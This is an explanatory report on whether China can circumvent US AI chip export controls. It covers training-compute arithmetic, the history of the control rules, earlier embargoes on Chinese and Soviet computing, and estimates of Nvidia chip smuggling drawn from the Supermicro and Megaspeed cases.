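# Can China get around chip export controls to train frontier AI models, and how long can compute governance last?

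## The chip controls and the argument about states and companies

Export controls are government rules on what companies may sell abroad and to whom. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

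An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The standard American example is Nvidia's H100, and the main Chinese one is Huawei's Ascend series. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. The controls rest on the idea that a developer without enough compute cannot train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time.

People disagree about how long the chip controls can hold against a country like China. Some expect Chinese companies to run short of chips and fall behind. Others expect the Chinese state to get around the controls eventually, using its money, engineers and power over those companies. The answer depends largely on what a training run consumes.

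### What a frontier training run needs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes AI models as the product of data, algorithms and compute, combined by skilled people. Of these, compute has grown fastest in cost. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and the largest AI supercomputers now hold more than 100,000 chips, with hardware costing billions of dollars. The chips also need fast links between them, cooling, and a lot of electricity.

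The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, written as FLOP. Four quantities determine it:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Sastry and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They gave the H100 a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second and assumed 30% utilisation, so each chip does about 300 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, 25,000 H100s would finish the run in 31 days. Using a rental price of $5.60 per chip per hour, Sastry and colleagues calculated a cost of roughly $100 million. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington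 think tank, reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips of an older type. A run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, at the same utilisation, would take about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer short of good chips can try to increase any term on the right side of the equation. It can smuggle or rent more chips, raise utilisation through better engineering, or train for longer. A nine-month run needs a third as many chips as a three-month run, but the model comes out six months later. Better algorithms reduce the other side of the equation, the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability.

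### Counting chips that are not alike

US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, close to the usual figure of 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. TPP can also be added up across a whole data centre. The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule with a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

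Chipmakers have an incentive to design around a limit on one number. The first rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China. CSIS counts 790,000 of these modified chips, the A800 and H800, before BIS closed the gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS then replaced link speed with performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the silicon. This makes it hard to escape the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

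To add up different chips, researchers use another unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market after October 2023, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, the H100's close successor. China probably bought around 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, converts them into only 224,000 H100e.

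TPP and H100e are both based on peak speed, so they overstate how useful weaker chips are for training. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them idle. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that Nvidia's link technology is more than ten times faster than the standard used with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has since built its own links for a system of 384 chips, but they reach less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth, and common machine learning software supports them less well. Such hardware can still train models, but less efficiently. If two clusters each count as 100,000 H100e, but one runs at 40% utilisation and the other at 20%, the second does half as much work in a year.

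Measuring chips in H100e can also understate their usefulness. Running a trained model for users, known as inference, depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 has unusually fast memory for its computing speed. ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 for inference. A total in H100e is therefore a reasonable first guide to training capacity, though it overstates Ascend chips, and a poor guide to how many users a country can serve.

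### What the United States and its allies withhold

Several steps in the long supply chain for AI chips depend on very few firms. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre processors, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. It designs its chips but relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. That foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor.

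The controls now cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and foundries. The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and the equipment to make them (CSIS, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*). In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*) and added HBM at the same time (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025, BIS added a rule for foundries (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*). Under this rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced processor is restricted, and can overcome that presumption only if, for instance,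 an approved designer or packaging company is involved.

The United States can apply its export controls to a factory in Taiwan because it claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology or tools. Allied governments have added their own rules, and the oldest control in the system is Dutch. In 2018 the United States began urging the Netherlands to block the sale of EUV machines to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and the Netherlands did so. Without that decision, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC would have had its first machine in 2019 and probably many more afterwards. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chipmaking tools similar to the American ones soon after October 2022. Taiwan and South Korea also enforce rules, but these have loopholes.

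For most of this period the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means no. But the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with allocations for individual countries. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made it possible to license chips as powerful as the H200. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could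 also apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes as the background to the rule of November 2026.

| Date | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | CSIS |
| 17 October 2023 | Performance density replaces link speed; more countries and tools covered | Mondaq |
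| December 2024 | HBM comes under control | Squire Patton Boggs |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of AI chips | Mondaq |
| 16 January 2025 | Due-diligence procedures for foundries and packaging companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended until 9 November 2026, unless extended | Bureau of Industry and Security |
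| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies; Diffusion Rule withdrawn | Jones Day |

### Why chips attracted governance proposals

Export controls are one form of compute governance, which means influencing who can develop AI, and how, by controlling or monitoring access to chips. Sastry and colleagues were the first to make the full case for it. They argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are information and therefore hard to contain once released. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and four of their properties make them easier to regulate.

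AI chips are detectable, at least in the large numbers needed to train frontier models. An Iowa data centre of the type that trained GPT-4 probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a cloud provider can disconnect a customer. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Finally, their supply is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues note that each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while EUV machines have only one.

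The regulator would also have relatively few chips to track. The same paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. On this basis, it discusses an international register of AI chips, reports from cloud providers on large training runs, and chips that stop working when a licence expires. It describes several of these ideas as speculative and some as dangerous if a government abused them.

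None of the four properties is absolute. An operator can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and even seeing one does not show what it is computing. Supply is concentrated today, but other countries have reasons to change that, and Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on governments being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and to notice diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a forbidden buyer. The controls themselves do not provide that ability. Ansari also separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, because a safeguard that stops one may not stop another.

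### The two claims

An AI company buys its chips from Nvidia, which depends on TSMC, which depends on ASML, and each of these suppliers would lose far more by breaking US rules than by losing one customer. If the company rents chips instead, the cloud provider faces the same risk. If it turns to smugglers, it pays more for an uncertain supply. It cannot build its own chip industry, because no lender will wait decades for a lithography machine and competitors would take its users in the meantime. More money would not help much. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

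A state has more ways than a company to deal with the same shortage. It can pay several times the market price, because a cluster that costs a few billion dollars is a small item in a great power's budget. It can order its companies to buy domestic chips, which guarantees a market for an inferior product while it improves. It can cover losses for years and finance whole industries that would never attract private money. It can also pool its companies' chips for one developer, and CSIS centres its argument on this last point. It projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, but it judged China's position by whether the country could concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, rather than by these totals. CSIS thought that China probably could, at the scale of the time. The controls may even help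 China by giving Beijing a reason to spend. In its other paper, CSIS says that they led China to intensify an already heavily subsidised effort.

I̶t is fair to reply that money does not by itself buy time, know-how or foreign suppliers.

EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and much of what ASML's engineers and suppliers learned is not for sale. A subsidised factory still has to make usable chips with the machines it has. In congressional testimony that AI Frontiers cites, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants the controls to stay, calculates that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's. Although CSIS emphasises concentration, it expects a patchwork of smuggled,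 modified and domestic chips to fail once a single training run needs millions of chips.

State direction also has drawbacks. AI Frontiers mentions media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, and suggests poor management by state-owned firms as one reason. The evidence for that figure is thin, but the explanation is plausible, because a company that buys chips to please the government has less reason to use them well.

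States and companies are also hard to separate. SMIC is partly state-owned, and the Chinese government has to get its chips through firms like SMIC and Huawei, which need the same foreign machines and memory as anyone else. The two sides disagree about which of the missing inputs a state can replace, and how soon.

### Three different goals

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute, points out that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model. The Council on Foreign Relations emphasizes the enormous gap in chip production. Both can be right, because the first point is about a single model and the second is about national chip supply. People in this debate often conflate three goals that require very different amounts of compute.

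The least demanding goal is to train one model at frontier scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. With 90 days of training and 30% utilisation, the formula gives about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nine times the compute used to train GPT-4. If slow links cut utilisation to 15%, the total is still more than four times GPT-4's. A state that cares about only a single run can also let it go on for longer than 90 days.

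Keeping pace every year is much harder, because the training compute needed keeps rising. If it goes on growing 4.1-fold a year, a developer will need 17 times as much after two years and 69 times as much after three. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters. The site now has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction, between absolute and relative capability. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach last year's level, which weakens any control meant to keep a country below a fixed level for good. They help a country much less if it wants to match the leader, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models.

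Serving users requires chips beyond those used for training. The demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at a minimum of 558,000 H100e. About 128,000 of these are for a training cluster, which leaves more than three-quarters for other work, mostly inference. The estimate rises to 2.8 million after allowing for chips in reserve, in transit or not yet in full use. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access, presumably because it did not have enough chips to meet demand.

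## Earlier embargoes on Chinese supercomputers and Soviet computers

Governments restricted rival states' access to computers before the October 2022 chip controls. In 2015 the United States cut off several Chinese supercomputing centres from American processors. During the Cold War, the Western allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union for about four decades. Both states built their own machines. China had the fastest computer in the world sixteen months after the 2015 ban, while the Soviet Union was well behind for most of those decades.

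### The 2015 ban and Sunway TaihuLight

At the start of 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built with Intel processors. On 18 February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS did so because, according to its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had built Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine with American processors, and the US government believed that China was using both for work on nuclear explosives.

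The rule does not mention Intel, and it provides for case-by-case review of licence applications. In practice, the United States refused to license Intel's Xeon processors for these centres. In April 2015, Samuel already called this a ban in a post to a supercomputing mailing list, *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers*.

In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses the Linpack test, which measures how fast a computer solves a large, dense system of equations. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) gives TaihuLight a score of 93 petaflops, or 93 thousand trillion operations a second, almost three times as much as Tianhe-2. It had 40,960 processors of a Chinese design, the SW26010, with 260 cores each. Rupp (2016) describes four groups of cores on every chip, each capable of 765 billion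 operations a second. That gives the machine's peak speed:

40,960 chips × 4 groups × 765 billion operations a second ≈ 125 petaflops

This matches the theoretical peak that SC Blog (2016) reports, so TaihuLight reached about 74% of its peak on Linpack. It reached that speed by using many slow cores. Each averaged 8.7 billion operations a second on Linpack, compared with 10.9 billion for each Tianhe-2 core, but TaihuLight had more than three times as many cores. Huawei now takes a similar approach by combining weaker AI chips in large clusters.

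The HPCG (2016) rankings, based on a second test called High Performance Conjugate Gradient, put TaihuLight third, behind Tianhe-2 and Japan's much smaller K computer. HPCG also solves equations, but most of their coefficients are zero, and the computer spends its time fetching scattered numbers from memory. According to The Next Platform, supercomputing sites had asked for a test of this kind because Linpack rewards raw arithmetic speed.

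| Machine | Cores | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 3.1 million | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| K computer | 0.7 million | 10.5 | 0.55 | 4.9% |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 10.6 million | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

TaihuLight's weak point was its ordinary DDR3 memory. According to Rupp, each group of cores could read only 34 gigabytes a second, or about 4.25 billion eight-byte numbers. To run at full speed, a group therefore had to perform about 180 operations on each number it fetched. Linpack allows this because a chip can load a block of numbers and reuse it many times. A calculation like HPCG does only about two operations per number, so memory alone would limit the chip to roughly 1% of its peak speed. Adding more chips of the same kind does not change that percentage.

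Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large, dense matrices, so it is closer to Linpack than to HPCG. The 0.3% figure would be far too pessimistic a guide to training on Chinese chips, though it is more relevant to inference.

### Did the ban produce the Chinese processor?

The processor programme was older than the ban. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine* reports that the same state research centre had installed the Sunway BlueLight in 2011, with a 16-core chip that was already the third generation of its line. That chip could do about 140 billion operations a second, and the SW26010 could do over 3 trillion. Sixteen months is very little time to design a processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and get the machine running, so most of the work on the SW26010 must have come before February 2015, though the ban may have made the government keener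 to finish it.

The ban did not cover the Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight. BIS listed the centre only in April 2021, along with Sunway Microelectronics and a chip design centre in Shanghai (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). Listing organisations by name also did not fully contain them. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* notes that BIS later had to add four aliases that NUDT had used since 2015.

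It is less clear who made the chips. TOP500 describes them as "exclusively designed and built in China", which suggests a Chinese foundry but does not identify it. The 2015 rule restricted four Chinese users of computers, so it put no new limits on the foundry's purchases of foreign chipmaking machines. The case is therefore good evidence that a state with a long-running programme can design a competitive processor and build one very large machine, but poor evidence about the controls since 2022, which also restrict chipmaking tools, memory and the use of foreign foundries.

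### Soviet computing under CoCom

The Soviet embargo was broader and lasted much longer. The United States and its allies ran it through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, where they agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc.

The Soviet Union had its first stored-program computer in 1951, only two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). It then fell behind, partly by choice. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers by the early 1960s if it had pressed for them, and that it must have decided not to. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their important M-20 and M-220 machines over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

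In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of compatible computers in which programs for a small model also ran on the larger ones. By 1970 it had built more than 35,000. The Soviet Union's own compatible family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and probably never reached 1,000 machines. In December 1967 Soviet officials announced a new family, Ryad, and by 1969 they and their East European allies had chosen IBM's design for it. Using a proven design lowered the risk and would let them use IBM's software, on which the company and its customers had spent several billion dollars.

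Ryad computers carried out the same instructions as IBM's machines but had different circuits, which Goodman calls "functional duplication". Their builders bought some IBM systems legally and could join the IBM users' group that exchanged programs. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* describes bogus companies in Western Europe that bought computers and smuggled them to Moscow, and reports that KGB agents evidently stole a System/360 from West Germany in the late 1960s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) says that the Soviet government set aside about half a billion roubles a year, worth roughly $1.4 billion in 1980, for Western military and industrial technology. The KGB had an order to get documents on the IBM 370, the System/360's successor. The same programme satisfied only about a third of its requests each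 year.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), a declassified assessment, concludes that IBM's technical information helped the Ryad designers more than any hardware they obtained. But having a design did not guarantee that Soviet factories could manufacture it. Soviet engineers copied a family of logic chips from Texas Instruments, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. Production problems then forced them to add a transistor to reach the same speed, probably because their factories had not mastered a process that American manufacturers used.

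The Soviet Union struggled to make computer memory even after buying a whole factory. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of plated-wire memory a year. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the plant made fewer than 8 million bits in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The Japanese machines worked, but the Soviet metal was too poor. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

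### How the Soviet lag changed

The gap in first deliveries widened until about 1970, then stayed much the same for mainframes, the large general-purpose computers that Ryad was meant to supply.

| Soviet product | Western counterpart | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESM, first stored-program computer (1951) | EDSAC, Britain (1949) | 2 years | Goodman |
| M-220, with transistors (1964) | Philco S-2000 (1958) | 6 years | Goodman |
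| First Ryad family (from 1972) | IBM System/360 | 7–8 years | CIA |
| Second Ryad family (late 1970s) | IBM System/370 | 7–8 years | CIA |
| First supercomputer (1985 at the earliest) | Cray-1 (1976) | at least 9 years | CIA |

These dates understate the Soviet lag, since a first delivery may be a single machine that barely works. CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) found that the Soviet bloc had made only 10–15% of the Ryad computers it planned for 1971–75. Goodman's figure is higher, at perhaps a third. In 1985, the CIA put the mainframe lag at 11 or 12 years, including about four years added for differences in quantity, quality and cost, and expected it to grow. The CIA's estimates rely heavily on Soviet publications and brochures, and the agency itself thought the published Ryad specifications were too optimistic. The general picture is still fairly reliable, because Goodman reached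 a similar one independently.

The embargo probably caused some of this lag, at least at the top end. JMC (1985), a note in the files of the American computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that blocking the smuggling of a new computer forces the copier to work from an older one, so even a six-month delay matters. But most of the causes the CIA lists are domestic: rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers with no reason to take risks. Goodman adds that the Soviet Union's travel restrictions kept its engineers from learning what the West would freely have taught them. He also points out that most companies in Western Europe and Japan struggled to compete with the Americans even without an embargo, so the Soviet Union would probably have lagged somewhat anyway.

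### Building a few machines and building many

In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed few machines. Other users faced shortages and delays. The agency estimated that Soviet factories had built five to ten Elbrus computers, their most ambitious design, each year since 1979. Cray was delivering a similar number of supercomputers, about seven a year, but the CIA did not consider the Elbrus powerful enough to be one. China's TaihuLight was a better machine than the Elbrus, but it was also a single project for a government customer. Both states could assign their best engineers and scarcest parts to one project regardless of price.

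This does not work for a whole economy. Goodman writes that Ryad plants met their quotas for processors but neglected disk drives, installation and repairs, because nobody rewarded them for that work. A replacement part could take a year to arrive. He cites a Soviet report on an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that ran its Ryad computer without air conditioning. The computer kept overheating, and the institute's machinery ran for three hours a day when the norm was fifteen. Reports of idle AI chips in China describe similar waste, but they are thinly supported.

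AI training differs from both cases in the number of chips it needs. TaihuLight has 40,960 processors, more than the roughly 25,000 chips OpenAI used for GPT-4, so a project of that size would have had enough chips, by count, for a frontier training run a few years ago. Today's largest AI supercomputers have more than twice as many chips as TaihuLight, and national totals run into the millions. Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, matters far more at this scale. If only one chip in five works, a factory has to make about 205,000 chips to fill a TaihuLight, which a government can easily afford. To supply a million working chips, it has to make five million, and the defective ones use up capacity on machines that the country cannot replace.

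The frontier that China has to match also moves faster than the one the Soviet Union faced. A Soviet ministry could do its accounts perfectly well on a seven-year-old computer design. But training compute is growing 4.1-fold a year, so an AI developer seven years behind the leader would have about one twenty-thousandth as much. A lag that long would leave China unable to compete in frontier models unless better algorithms made up the difference.

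China has much stronger commercial demand for chips than the Soviet Union had. American computer makers improved their products because customers complained, and chipmakers learned from volume, since a long production run quickly shows which manufacturing steps ruin the most chips. The CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world, which shipped 60 million in 1983. China has large technology companies that need AI chips to serve their own users and can tell Huawei what is wrong with its products. But if the government pools those chips for one national training run, it takes them away from the companies whose orders pay for the next generation of chips.

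## Smuggled Nvidia chips

Brokers have moved large numbers of banned Nvidia chips into China since the controls began. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the AI compute inside China, eight times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

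The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Smuggling is a useful extra source of chips at the low end, but at the high end it has supplied more compute than legal imports and Chinese factories combined. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Two ways of counting

Smuggled chips are diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold to users in China. Epoch AI made one estimate of the smuggled total from diversions and another from sales. Both estimates used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results.

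Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch adjusts this figure down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that journalists and investigators found 25% of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper bound as 60%. The assumption is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25% and 33%. The assumed rate is higher than for some other kinds of illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

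In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that is true and reached China ÷ detection rate

For the two largest cases, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of both ranges, and assuming that reports are 80% accurate, leaves about 153,000 H100e of the original 282,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

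| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is close to the range in the table, so most of the uncertainty comes from a rate that nobody has measured.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The low ends of those ranges multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends to 1.8 million. For 2025, it widens the range for the number of vendors and allows for bigger sellers between April and July, when the United States had blocked sales of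 the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months. Epoch AI also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The result, 660,000, is nearer to the estimate with less weight because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They probably aren't, since several cases appear in both estimates and both depend on what reporters managed to find, so the true uncertainty is likely to be somewhat larger than the published interval.

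### How the earlier estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used this estimate, counted each chip as one H100 equivalent (H100e), and ran its own simulation for 2025.

| Median estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
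|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Epoch AI's two years do not add up to its total because medians of skewed distributions cannot simply be added.)

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, a chip equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. This assumption seems reasonable, since the Financial Times had described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and the easiest to find.

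The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its resale estimate. A single case can also change the result a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment became public.

### The Supermicro indictment

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei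 Sun, a contractor. The indictment does not name the servers' manufacturer, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specify that about $510 million of them were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the company could not use or store so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The $2.5 billion is therefore the most this buyer could have passed on, and the real figure may be well below it.

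Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e, slightly more than the 25,000 H100s needed to repeat GPT-4's training run in a month. If the allegation is true, those chips moved in a few weeks. However, prosecutors describe a network of brokers selling to Chinese customers, and there is no public evidence that one buyer received all the chips.

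Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). His plea doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has not pleaded guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the law presumes both innocent. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people accused of helping to forge documents for illegal server exports. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica). That month, Super Micro said an independent review had found no knowledge of the scheme among its current senior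 management.

The case complicates the argument that chip suppliers won't break US rules because they have too much to lose. The company does, but an employee or a broker who profits from each sale may still be willing to break them. The company's own exposure is also limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. They may not ignore warning signs to avoid knowing, but a prosecutor has to show that they did.

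### The missing Megaspeed chips

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that puts Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them having gone to China.

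Some later reporting supports the worse explanation. The Wall Street Journal found that Megaspeed legally provided computing capacity from Malaysia to the Chinese company Alibaba, and that some of its servers then went to a Shanghai technology company in violation of US controls. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), which relays the Journal's story. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported chips, but Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence of it (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to inventory its chips.

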